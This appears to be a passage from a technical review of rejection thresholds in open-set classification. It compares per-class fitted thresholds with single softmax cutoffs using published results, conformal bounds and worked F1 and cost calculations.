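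Per-class thresholds would be unnecessary if the score were the likelihood ratio or any increasing function of it. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) makes this point using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a cutoff on the likelihood ratio has the lowest false acceptance rate among all rules with the same false rejection rate. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives the same form of rule as Narasimhan and colleagues for systems that must also avoid confusing seen classes with one another.

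### Estimating the missing half from unlabelled inputs

Once a system is in use, it receives unseen inputs mixed with seen ones. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, use this unlabelled mixture to estimate what the seen scores leave out. Their method, BCOPS, has three steps for each seen class:

1. Train a two-way classifier to tell the class's training examples from a batch of unlabelled inputs. Its output estimates how common an input is in the class compared with the batch.
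2. Run it on examples of the class that it did not train on, and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass.
3. Reject any new input that fails the threshold of every class.

An input that is common in the batch but rare in every seen class gets a low score from all the classifiers. Guan and Tibshirani compared this score with two others in a simulation with two seen classes. The seen classes differed in the first of ten features. The outliers, which made up a third of the test inputs, were shifted to one side in the second feature. All three methods used a 95% threshold for each class.

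| Score | Outliers rejected | Seen inputs given only the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the class | 46% | 57% |
| Density of the class relative to all seen classes | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The score in the second row contains the same kind of information as an ordinary classifier's output. It did worst on outliers because the feature that separates the seen classes doesn't help detect outliers. Every row used the same threshold rule, so the gain came from changing the score.

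The batch also helps choose what percentage of each seen class to accept. In records of network connections, about 3.5% of the test data were intrusions of types absent from training. Guan and Tibshirani estimated that thresholds accepting 99.95% of each seen class would reject 95% of these intrusions. Accepting a fixed 95% would have rejected about 100 times as many connections from seen classes.

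A bank could use its log of past requests as the batch. The method depends on the batch containing enough inputs from unseen classes, and the bank would have to retrain the two-way classifiers when customers started asking about something new.

### Known and unknown damage in liver tissue

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests per-class thresholds on microscope images of mouse liver. The network labels each pixel as healthy or as one of several known kinds of damage, and rejects pixels that fit none. The unseen classes were dying cells and faults in staining or processing. The main score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from the average of the predicted class, adjusted for how the features vary together.

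| Score | Thresholds | Known damage rejected as unknown | Unseen classes labelled as known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Single | 28.1% | 0.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class-wise | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Top logit | Single | 2.1% | 25.4% |
| Top logit | Class-wise | 2.8% | 19.9% |
| MSP | Single | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| MSP | Class-wise | 2.0% | 37.5% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, healthy tissue scores differently from damaged tissue, so a single threshold that suits healthy tissue rejects much of the known damage. Class-wise thresholds largely fixed this but accepted many more unseen inputs. Graf and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile because known damage is likely to be more common than unknown damage. A pathologist also examines the tissue whether the damage is labelled known or unknown, and the system classified very few damaged pixels as healthy (0.20% with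 the single threshold and 0.16% with class-wise thresholds).

Part of the change comes from the class-wise rule being more lenient overall, not from using separate thresholds. Graf and colleagues tuned the acceptance percentage for each method, and the resulting Mahalanobis thresholds accepted 98.6% of the calibration pixels under the single rule and 99.6% under the class-wise rule. With the top logit and the MSP, both rules used 99.8%, and class-wise thresholds had the opposite effect, with slightly more false rejections and fewer false acceptances.

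The class-wise Mahalanobis thresholds rejected about 0.4% of the pixels under each label during calibration, but 3.6% of known damage in the test. Graf and colleagues calibrated on training and validation data together, so the training scores may have been too good to represent new data, as they can be with DOC.

### Malware that changes over time

Malware detectors face a related problem, because new malware looks less and less like the programs in the training data. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) improved an earlier system, Transcend, that rejects such unfamiliar programs using per-class thresholds. Transcend replaces each score with a *p-value*, the share of the predicted class's calibration examples that fit the class no better than the new input does. Rejecting every input with a p-value of 5% or less would be the class-wise 95% rule.

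Transcend lets the percentage differ between classes and chooses it from labelled calibration data. Barbero and colleagues looked for the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted programs while rejecting fewer than 15%. Their search resembles that of Fumera and colleagues. Like DeVries and Taylor's method, it uses the classifier's own mistakes in place of unseen inputs. The number of threshold combinations grows exponentially with the number of classes, but random search can find good thresholds with fewer trials. In one test with two classes, 10,000 random trials reached an F1 of 0.99, the same as a grid search of 1,317,520 combinations.

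One classifier was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. With thresholds calibrated on one held-out set, F1 on accepted apps averaged 0.76 over the 48 months, compared with 0.44 without rejection. Thresholds on the classifier's output probabilities gave 0.39. The rejection rate started near the calibrated rate and rose each year as the apps changed.

Barbero and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.76 and 0.39 to the p-values. But within one predicted class, a p-value rises whenever the score does, so per-class thresholds on either can produce the same decisions. If the probabilities rank apps in the same order as the underlying scores, the gap must come from something else, such as how the search chose the thresholds. The experiment also didn't test a single cutoff on the p-values, so it doesn't show how much the separate thresholds contributed.

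### Classes with few examples

Five per cent of 50 examples is 2.5, so a 95% threshold for a class with 50 validation examples lies around its second or third lowest score. One mislabelled example can move it a long way. *Conformal prediction*, a family of methods that turn validation scores into thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, makes this uncertainty exact. With n validation examples and a permitted false rejection rate α, the threshold is the r-th lowest score, where

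r = α × (n + 1), rounded down

New examples of the class then pass with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided they come from the same source as the validation examples. That probability is an average over all the validation sets the developer might have drawn. For one particular set, the class's true acceptance rate follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − r and r. With α = 5%, this gives:

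| Validation examples | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of the acceptance rate | Chance that the class accepts less than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 39 | 2nd lowest | 3.4 points | 8.8% |
| 99 | 5th lowest | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 0.7 points | Almost zero |

With fewer than 19 examples, r is zero and no finite threshold provides the guarantee, so the system would have to accept every input with that label to meet it.

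In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested a single threshold on ImageNet, aiming to accept the right label for 90% of images. It accepted the right label for only 50.8% of water jugs but for 99.2% of flamingos. They then compared three rules, using the softmax probability as the score, by the average gap in percentage points between a class's acceptance rate and 90%.

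| Validation images per class | Single threshold | One threshold per class | One threshold per group of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With 20 or fewer images per class, separate thresholds gave less even results across classes than the single threshold did. They were also far too lenient. Ding and colleagues' system returns every label whose score passes, and with 10 images per class it returned an average of 354 labels per image using separate thresholds and 1.9 using the single threshold.

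The last column shows their remedy, which pools classes with similar scores. They summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, group the classes with a standard clustering algorithm, and set one threshold per group from separate examples. If the score distributions within a group differ by at most ε at every cutoff, each class's acceptance rate is at least 1 − α − ε. Classes with too few examples to join a group use the threshold calculated from all classes together.

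Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 examples, thresholds shared within groups of classes from about 20 to 75 examples, and a separate threshold for each class once the rarest class has at least 100. These figures are for a 90% target. A 95% target needs more data, since a finite threshold then requires at least 19 examples instead of 9.

Uneven class sizes make this harder. *MARVEL* (2026) reports that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident on common classes and give unreliable scores to rare ones, so detectors often mistake inputs from rare classes for unseen ones. Rare classes would therefore benefit most from their own thresholds, but they have the fewest examples to set them with. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method and leave it to future work. Pooling classes helps only if a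 rare class has enough examples to assign it to a group, and at a 95% target Ding and colleagues' procedure requires at least 19 examples for that step alone.

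## Precision and recall as the share of unseen inputs grows

DOC's thresholds never fall below 0.5, so on the same network it accepts only inputs that a flat cutoff of 0.5 also accepts, and it gives them the same labels. Its recall on the seen classes is therefore no higher than the flat cutoff's, and its recall for the rejection class is no lower.

A stricter threshold usually raises precision for a seen class, because unseen inputs tend to be more common among borderline scores than among high ones. But precision falls if genuine inputs make up a larger share of the removed inputs than of all the inputs with that label. For example, the bank's classifier labelled 116 requests as lost-card reports and was right about 95 of them, a precision of 0.819. If a stricter threshold removed ten genuine reports and one unseen request, 85 of the remaining 105 would be genuine, and precision would drop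 to 0.810. This is most likely in a class that attracts few unseen inputs.

Quantile thresholds, which *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) also uses, have no such guarantee, so seen-class recall can rise or fall. One accepted set contains the other only if the developer compares two settings of the quantile, because every threshold then moves in the same direction.

### F1 at different seen shares

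Whether the extra precision is worth the lost recall depends on how many unseen inputs arrive. Let R be the recall on seen inputs, A the false acceptance rate and r the number of unseen inputs per seen input. To keep the formula short, suppose that every seen input the system accepts gets the right label. For each seen input there are then, on average, R correct acceptances, 1 − R false rejections and rA false acceptances. This gives

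precision = R / (R + rA)

F1 = 2R / (2R + (1 − R) + rA) = 2R / (1 + R + rA)

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* has the same expression for precision, written in terms of the unseen share π, where r = π / (1 − π).

In this invented example, the single softmax cutoff has R = 0.95 and A = 0.30, and the per-class fitted thresholds have R = 0.88 and A = 0.10.

| Seen share | r | Precision, flat | Precision, fitted | F1, flat | F1, fitted |
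|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

R and A are the same in every row, and only the share of unseen inputs changes. When three in four inputs are unseen, the single cutoff accepts almost as many unseen inputs as seen ones. When one in ten is unseen, the single cutoff accepts few unseen inputs, so the fitted thresholds have few false acceptances to prevent and their main effect is to reject more seen inputs.

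Setting the two F1 values equal gives the crossover, with subscript 1 for the flat cutoff and 2 for the fitted thresholds:

r = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₂A₁ − R₁A₂)

Here r = 0.07 / 0.169 = 0.41, which is a seen share of about 71%. The fitted thresholds have the higher F1 below that share and the flat cutoff above it. Shu and colleagues' own results reverse in this way on one of their two text collections. The crossover is sensitive to the rates:

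| Change to the example | Crossover (seen share) |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Fitted recall 0.93 instead of 0.88 | 90% |
| Fitted recall 0.80 instead of 0.88 | 49% |
| Flat cutoff's false acceptance rate 0.60 instead of 0.30 | 86% |
| Flat cutoff's false acceptance rate 0.15 instead of 0.30 | 35% |

The fitted thresholds are the better choice over a wide range of shares of seen inputs if they lose little recall or if the network gives many unseen inputs high scores. If they don't raise precision at all, the single cutoff has the higher F1 at every share of seen inputs.

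Real classifiers also confuse seen classes with one another. If C is the share of seen inputs that the system accepts with the right label and M the share it accepts with a wrong one, the formula becomes

F1 = 2C / (1 + C + M + rA)

The bank's confusion matrix has C = 0.91, M = 0.03, A = 0.233 and r = 3, so F1 is 0.69. The same classifier would have an F1 of 0.91 with the mix in Larson and colleagues' test set, which has about one out-of-scope request for every 4.5 supported ones.

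The best cutoff also depends on the mix of seen and unseen inputs. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that, for a yes-or-no classifier with calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 it can achieve. If the best F1 for telling seen inputs from unseen ones is 0.93 when 75% of inputs are seen and 0.81 when 25% are, the best cutoffs on the probability of being seen are 0.465 and 0.405. That probability itself depends on the mix, so these similar cutoffs set very different requirements. At a seen share of 75%, an input passes if it is at least 0.29 times as common among seen inputs as among unseen ones. At 25%, it must be at least twice as common. The scores of a network trained only on seen classes don't change with the mix, so the right cutoff on them rises as the seen share falls.

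### More unseen inputs or fewer seen classes

A hold-out test lowers the seen share by hiding more classes. The test set then contains more unseen inputs per seen input, which lowers precision even if A stays constant. The network also trains on fewer classes, which can change A. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* describes both as difficulties for DOC, and its experiments combine the two effects. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues also combine them, and they report that the performance of all their baselines drops sharply as the proportion of known classes falls.

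The formula can separate the effect of the mix from the effect of training on fewer classes. In the invented example, the flat cutoff's F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.67 as the seen share drops from 75% to 25% and A stays at 0.30. If training on fewer classes also raised A to 0.45, F1 would fall to 0.58. The mix would then account for 0.26 of the total fall of 0.35, and the training for 0.09.

*Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (2021) changed only the test set, keeping the ten handwritten digits as seen classes and adding between 2 and 47 classes of letters as unseen ones. Macro-F1 generally fell as the number of letters rose. Some letters look more like digits than others, but the letters were chosen at random and the results averaged over five draws, so A should have stayed about the same on average. The fall was therefore probably caused mainly by the growing number of unseen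 inputs.

*Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) ran a similar experiment with 15 seen classes of photographs and 15 to 85 unseen ones, but measured accuracy. A plain linear output layer got worse quickly as unseen classes were added, while the paper's own method held up well. Unlike F1, accuracy averages C and 1 − A in proportion to the seen and unseen inputs, so a growing share of unseen inputs lowers it only if the system handles them worse than seen ones. In the invented example, as the seen share drops from 75% to 25%, the flat cutoff's accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.76, while the fitted thresholds' accuracy rises from 0.885 to 0.895.

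The evidence on whether more training classes help is mixed. *Distribution Networks for Open Set Learning* (2018) found that recognition of unseen handwritten digits tended to improve as more digits were seen in training. In a 1-vs-rest layer, a plausible reason is that extra classes give each sigmoid more varied negatives. If the bank's balance sigmoid has only transfers and lost cards as negatives, it may learn to accept any request about an account, including the overdraft request. With overdrafts, loans and fees among its negatives, it would have to learn a narrower definition of a balance enquiry.

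*MOS* (2021) found the opposite with softmax. Its baseline network rejected inputs using an MSP cutoff that accepted 95% of seen images. As the number of ImageNet classes used for training grew from 50 to 1,000, the false acceptance rate rose from 17.34% to 76.94%. With 1,000 classes, many seen images resemble several classes, so their MSPs drop and the 95% cutoff must drop too. An unseen image also has more classes to resemble. A hold-out test with 25% of classes seen could therefore have a higher or lower A than one with 75%, depending on the score and the number of classes.

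Researchers could separate the two effects by discarding some of the hidden-class test inputs so that r is the same in every setting. Reporting R and A separately would be nearly as useful, since readers could then calculate F1 for whatever mix they expect.

### Openness

Many papers plot their results against openness, Scheirer and colleagues' measure of how many classes are missing from training. Its formula includes a square root so that openness rises gradually instead of approaching 1 with only moderate numbers of classes. Scheirer and colleagues deliberately left out the number of examples per class, because it affects a classifier's accuracy but is not a property of the problem.

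Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, found a flaw in the formula. With 10 training classes, 15 test classes and 3 target classes, it gives 1 − √(20/18), which is negative. They replaced the target classes with the training classes:

O* = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

The same case now gives 10.6%. In an ordinary hold-out test, the target classes are the training classes, so both versions of the formula agree. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, misprints O* by using the number of unknown classes instead of the number of test classes. With 15 seen and 5 unseen classes, the misprinted formula gives −22% instead of 7%.

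*Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) uses a simpler definition, the share of all labels that are unseen in training. If every class has the same number of test inputs, this equals the share of test inputs that come from unseen classes.

| Seen newsgroups, out of 20 | Openness | Share of labels unseen | r with equal class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 75% | 3 |
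| 10 | 18% | 50% | 1 |
| 15 | 7% | 25% | 0.33 |

All these definitions count classes, but precision depends on how many inputs come from unseen classes. Suppose a service supports five kinds of request and customers might ask about 15 others, an openness of 37%. If three in four requests are about the others, the fitted thresholds in the invented example have the higher F1, 0.81 against 0.67. If only one in fifty is, the flat cutoff has the higher F1, 0.97 against 0.94.

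Geng and colleagues' comparison shows that two tests with the same openness and the same ratio of unseen to seen inputs can differ widely in difficulty. They tested W-SVM, a method based on support vector machines, on pen-written digits with five seen and five unseen classes, and on pictures of objects with ten of each. Openness was 18.35% in both tests, and r was about 2.5 in both because they used 40% of the seen-class examples and all of the unseen-class ones. Adding the unseen classes cut the F-measure from 98.8% to 88.4% on the digits, but only from 86.8% to 84.5% on the objects. If performance on the seen inputs did not change, the formula gives a false acceptance rate of roughly 9% for the digits and 2% for the objects. *Open-world machine learning* calls the similarity between unseen and seen classes a more rational measure of difficulty than openness.

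### How much rejection counts

The F1 formula above covers only the seen classes, so it does not count correct rejections. Geng and colleagues recommend computing F1 this way, arguing that it makes no sense to treat all unseen inputs as one more class because the classifier has no examples from which to learn it.

*OpenAUC* (2022) proved that a system that accepts every unseen input can have the same seen-class F1 as one that rejects many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 seen inputs and 100 unseen ones. System A labels 900 seen inputs correctly, gives the other 100 a wrong seen label and rejects all the unseen inputs. System B also labels 900 correctly, but it rejects the other 100 seen inputs and accepts all the unseen ones. Both systems assign 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, and both leave 100 seen inputs without the right label, so both have an F1 of 0.90.

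Shu and colleagues' macro-F1 gives rejection the same weight as each seen class. With five of 20 newsgroups seen, rejection gets 17% of the weight, although 75% of the test documents come from unseen classes. With 15 seen, it gets 6% of the weight, and 25% of the documents come from unseen classes.

The choice of average can change which rule scores higher. The next table uses the same invented rates and spreads the false acceptances evenly over the seen classes.

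| Seen classes, out of 20 | Rule | Seen-class F1 | Rejection F1 | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flat | 0.667 | 0.816 | 0.691 | 0.778 |
| 5 | Fitted | 0.807 | 0.928 | 0.827 | 0.898 |
| 15 | Flat | 0.927 | 0.757 | 0.916 | 0.884 |
| 15 | Fitted | 0.920 | 0.796 | 0.912 | 0.889 |

With 15 seen classes, the single softmax cutoff has the higher macro-F1 and the per-class fitted thresholds have the higher weighted F1. The differences are small, but published comparisons sometimes rely on differences of this size.

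*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) objects to macro-F1 for another reason: it treats all classes alike, although accepting an unseen input has different consequences from confusing two seen classes. The paper also criticizes evaluations that choose a threshold for each class on the test set and report only the highest F1. That practice would inflate the scores of per-class thresholds in particular, as it may have done in Fumera and colleagues' experiment.

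### Unequal costs

F1 has a fixed exchange rate between errors. A developer who knows what the errors cost can use those costs instead. Let u be the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false rejection. The expected cost per seen input is then proportional to

(1 − R) + u × r × A

and the fitted thresholds are cheaper when

u × r > (R₁ − R₂) / (A₁ − A₂)

The right-hand side is 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35 in the invented example.

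| Cost of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection | Fitted thresholds cheaper below a seen share of |
|---|---|
| One third | 49% |
| Equal | 74% |
| 3 times | 90% |
| 10 times | 97% |

Because u and r appear only as a product, tripling the number of unseen inputs has the same effect on the choice as tripling the penalty for accepting one. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* proves more generally that the best possible rule multiplies the penalty for accepting an unseen input by π / (1 − π).

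When all errors count equally, the rule with the higher accuracy is better. Van den Bergh and colleagues choose their operational cutoffs by accuracy, weighting seen and unseen inputs by their numbers in the test set. A service with a different mix of seen and unseen inputs would need different weights, and probably a different cutoff.

The formula leaves out confusion between seen classes. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) notes that an accepted input can be a false acceptance or get the wrong seen label, while a rejected input can only be a false rejection. A stricter threshold therefore prevents some wrong labels as well as false acceptances. If a wrong label is worse than a rejection, the fitted thresholds are attractive at somewhat higher seen shares than the table suggests.

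The harm from an error can also differ between classes. If a false rejection does the most harm to customers with a stolen card, lost-card reports need a lenient threshold, but in the earlier example DOC set the stricter threshold for them.

### When nobody knows the seen share

*Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that thresholds are hard to set because the proportion of unseen inputs cannot be estimated without prior knowledge. Some earlier work recommended setting them according to the openness of the problem. Geng and colleagues consider this unreasonable because a developer usually knows nothing about the unseen classes. They set all thresholds before testing, based on the seen classes.

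One option is to set limits on recall (R) and the false acceptance rate (A), which do not depend on the share of unseen inputs. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* recommends this when that share is unknown, and a limit on precision when it is known. The false acceptance rate needed to meet a precision target can vary widely with the share. For a precision of 0.90 at a recall of 0.90, it can be as high as 30% when 75% of inputs come from seen classes, but only 3.3% when 25% do.

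A running service can estimate its seen share from its logs. If the bank labels 200 past requests by hand and finds that 40 belong to no supported class, its seen share is about 80%, probably between 74% and 86%. With the invented rates, that is above the F1 crossover of 71%, which favours the flat cutoff. If the bank thinks a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, the relevant crossover is 90%, and the fitted thresholds are the better choice. The 40 unseen requests also give the bank a rough estimate of A for each rule on its own traffic.

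## What the comparisons measured

Most published comparisons test a softmax cutoff of 0.5 against the full DOC method, including its sigmoid layer. Only a few change the thresholds alone.

### One sigmoid network, two threshold rules

Shu and colleagues ran the first such test in 2017, comparing DOC with its fitted thresholds to DOC with a flat cutoff of 0.5. They used 20 Newsgroups and a collection of Amazon reviews, where the classifier had to identify which of 50 kinds of product a review was about. The figures are macro-F1 in percent.

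| Classes seen | Newsgroups, 0.5 | Newsgroups, fitted | Gain | Reviews, 0.5 | Reviews, fitted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75.9 | 82.3 | +6.4 | 51.1 | 61.2 | +10.1 |
| 50% | 84.0 | 85.2 | +1.2 | 63.6 | 64.8 | +1.2 |
| 75% | 87.4 | 86.2 | −1.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 | +0.4 |

Fitting a threshold for each class helped a lot when most test documents came from unseen classes, and hardly at all when most came from seen ones. On the newsgroups, it did slightly worse than the single cutoff, as expected from the crossover in the previous section. The paper gives no standard deviations, so gaps of about one point could be noise.

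With all classes seen, both versions scored 92.6 on the newsgroups and 69.8 on the reviews. Stricter thresholds would normally reject at least a few more documents, so Shu and colleagues probably switched rejection off for that setting. If so, these results don't show how much fitting lowers the score when no inputs come from unseen classes.

They also ran OpenMax on a softmax version of the network. With 25% of the newsgroups seen, it scored 35.7, 40 points below DOC with a flat cutoff. On the reviews the gap was only 9.5 points, about as much as fitting the thresholds added there. They left OpenMax at its default tail size of 20, which did badly in their later tests on handwritten characters, so part of the gap may come from poor tuning.

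*Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* repeated the test on 100 categories of Amazon products, with 100 training descriptions per category and three networks. Two of them, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads text word by word, were trained on the descriptions of the seen categories. The third used features from an encoder already trained to sort products into 1,000 categories, with 400 descriptions of each.

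| Seen categories | Network | Weighted F1, 0.5 | Weighted F1, fitted | Macro-F1, 0.5 | Macro-F1, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | CNN | 53.3 | 85.7 | 55.0 | 76.8 |
| 25 | LSTM | 57.9 | 80.3 | 57.6 | 70.5 |
| 25 | Pretrained encoder | 82.9 | 88.5 | 75.1 | 80.8 |
| 50 | CNN | 70.6 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 83.8 |
| 50 | LSTM | 69.5 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| 50 | Pretrained encoder | 82.5 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
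| 75 | CNN | 81.2 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| 75 | LSTM | 77.7 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 85.5 |
| 75 | Pretrained encoder | 83.8 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 87.9 |

The network mattered as much as the share of seen classes. With 25 classes seen, fitting added 32 points of weighted F1 to the CNN but fewer than 6 to the pretrained encoder. With 75 seen, the encoder gained nothing. The standard deviations over ten runs are below 2 points, so the large gains exceed the variation between runs. But the runs differ in the network's random starting weights, apparently not in which classes are seen, and a different choice of classes could change the results by more than those deviations.

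Weighted F1 and macro-F1 also reveal something that the paper doesn't print. Every category has 50 test descriptions, so the two figures are different averages of the same two numbers, the mean F1 of the seen categories and the F1 of the rejection class. Solving for those two gives:

| Seen categories | Network | Seen-class F1, 0.5 | Seen-class F1, fitted | Rejection F1, 0.5 | Rejection F1, fitted |
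|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | CNN | 55.1 | 76.3 | 52.6 | 88.9 |
| 25 | Pretrained encoder | 74.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 91.3 |
| 50 | CNN | 77.2 | 83.8 | 64.0 | 82.9 |
| 50 | Pretrained encoder | 84.4 | 85.3 | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| 75 | CNN | 87.3 | 88.1 | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| 75 | Pretrained encoder | 88.6 | 88.1 | 69.6 | 71.0 |

With fitting, F1 on the seen classes rose at all three settings for the LSTM and at all but one for the pretrained encoder, where it fell by about half a point with 75 categories seen. The paper had warned that fitting might harm these classes. Fitting could only lower recall on them, so where F1 rose, the gain in precision must have outweighed any loss in recall.

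The flat cutoff already worked well on the pretrained encoder, so the fitted thresholds had few false acceptances left to remove. Results for L2AC, the paper's own method, also suggest that a good enough score can make up for a crude threshold. With a flat cutoff of 0.5, L2AC reached weighted F1 scores of 93.1, 86.5 and 84.7 with 25, 50 and 75 categories seen, higher than DOC with the encoder and fitted thresholds at every setting. Unlike DOC, L2AC had been trained on 900 other categories to do a kind of rejection.

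### The same test on softmax scores

All of these networks end in sigmoids. *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (Lin and Xu, 2020), which introduced SofterMax, compared the two rules on softmax outputs instead, so it is the most direct test of fitted thresholds against a softmax cutoff. It used three dialogue datasets: SNIPS, with 7 kinds of command to a voice assistant; ATIS, with 18 kinds of airline enquiry; and SwDA, telephone conversations in which each utterance has one of 42 functions, such as asking a question or agreeing.

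They tried four methods on each: a softmax cutoff of 0.5, DOC's fitted thresholds on softmax outputs, ordinary DOC with sigmoids, and SofterMax. The table gives the F1 of the rejection class.

| Collection | Classes seen | Softmax, 0.5 | Softmax, fitted | Sigmoid, fitted (DOC) | SofterMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 25% | none | 72.8 | 72.5 | 78.8 |
| SNIPS | 50% | 6.2 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 70.5 |
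| SNIPS | 75% | 8.3 | 61.8 | 63.9 | 67.2 |
| ATIS | 25% | 8.1 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| ATIS | 50% | 15.3 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| ATIS | 75% | 17.2 | 39.7 | 37.7 | 40.7 |
| SwDA | 25% | 19.3 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| SwDA | 50% | 18.4 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| SwDA | 75% | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

On SNIPS and ATIS, the flat cutoff caught very few unseen inputs, while fitted thresholds on the same kind of score made a usable detector. The first row is missing a figure because a quarter of seven intents rounds to two, and with two classes a softmax cutoff of 0.5 rejects nothing. *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) lists results for the same setting with a newer network. There, the softmax cutoff has a rejection F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 28.57%, or two sevenths, because the network labelled every seen command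 correctly but also accepted every unseen one.

With fitted thresholds, softmax and sigmoid outputs scored within about two points of each other, and neither was consistently ahead. Lin and Xu suggest that DOC therefore works because of its thresholds, not its sigmoids. Their experiment doesn't quite settle this because it omits sigmoids with a fixed threshold of 0.5, which did well on the newsgroups in 2017. Perhaps either sigmoids or fitted thresholds are enough to fix a softmax cutoff of 0.5, and adding the other helps less.

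SofterMax did better still on SNIPS and ATIS, beating fitted thresholds on plain softmax by 1 to 6 points. Lin and Xu credit its temperature scaling, which used fitted temperatures between 1.27 and 1.49. However, on SNIPS, where the gain was largest, temperature scaling did not make the probabilities more accurate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.01% to 0.1% with 25% of classes seen. SofterMax also uses a multiplier of 2, while the paper gives no multiplier for its DOC rows, which may have kept the default of 3. A stricter multiplier could explain some of the difference.

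SwDA is the exception, with a classifier that got only 77% of utterances right when trained on all 42 classes, compared with 97% or more on the other two collections. Scores for the seen classes were probably so spread out that most fitted thresholds fell to the minimum of 0.5, which would make the two rules nearly identical.

There were also very few utterances from unseen classes, because Lin and Xu made large classes more likely to be seen. In SwDA, the largest quarter of the classes holds 90.9% of the training data. If 3% of the test utterances are unseen and a rule rejects 10% of the seen ones, at most a quarter of its rejections can be correct. This may also explain why rejection F1 fell sharply on ATIS, where class sizes are just as uneven, when 75% of the classes were seen.

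Lin and Xu show seen-class results only in bar charts. They report that SofterMax improved overall classification on SNIPS and ATIS and did not degrade it on SwDA.

### A softmax cutoff against DOC on BERT

The best-known figures come from a different design, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, once with a softmax layer and an MSP cutoff of 0.5, and once as DOC. They reported separate F1 scores for the rejection class and the seen classes. Two years later, in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) reran the baselines with the group's own software package, TEXTOIR.

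The datasets are Banking, with 77 kinds of customer query; Larson and colleagues' dataset, with 150 intents and a set of out-of-scope requests; and StackOverflow, with titles of programming questions on 20 subjects. Each table cell gives the F1 for rejection followed by the F1 for seen classes.

| Collection | Classes seen | MSP, 2020 | DOC, 2020 | MSP, 2022 | DOC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
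| Banking | 25% | 41.4 / 50.6 | 61.4 / 57.9 | 39.4 / 50.5 | 76.6 / 65.2 |
| Banking | 50% | 41.2 / 72.0 | 55.1 / 73.6 | 46.3 / 73.2 | 72.7 / 78.4 |
| Banking | 75% | 39.2 / 84.4 | 50.6 / 83.9 | 46.1 / 85.0 | 63.5 / 84.1 |
| 150 intents | 25% | 50.9 / 47.5 | 82.0 / 66.0 | 59.3 / 51.0 | 90.8 / 75.5 |
| 150 intents | 50% | 57.6 / 70.6 | 79.0 / 78.3 | 63.7 / 72.8 | 87.5 / 83.8 |
| 150 intents | 75% | 59.1 / 82.6 | 72.9 / 83.7 | 63.9 / 83.7 | 83.9 / 87.9 |
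| StackOverflow | 25% | 13.0 / 42.8 | 41.3 / 49.0 | 11.7 / 42.7 | 62.5 / 56.3 |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 24.0 / 66.9 | 25.4 / 66.6 | 26.9 / 66.3 | 71.2 / 77.4 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 34.0 / 80.9 | 16.8 / 79.0 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 65.3 / 85.6 |

DOC had a higher rejection F1 than the softmax cutoff in eight of the nine settings in 2020 and in all nine in 2022. Its advantage on the seen classes was smaller and less consistent, and the softmax cutoff was slightly ahead on them in both years when 75% of the Banking classes were seen.

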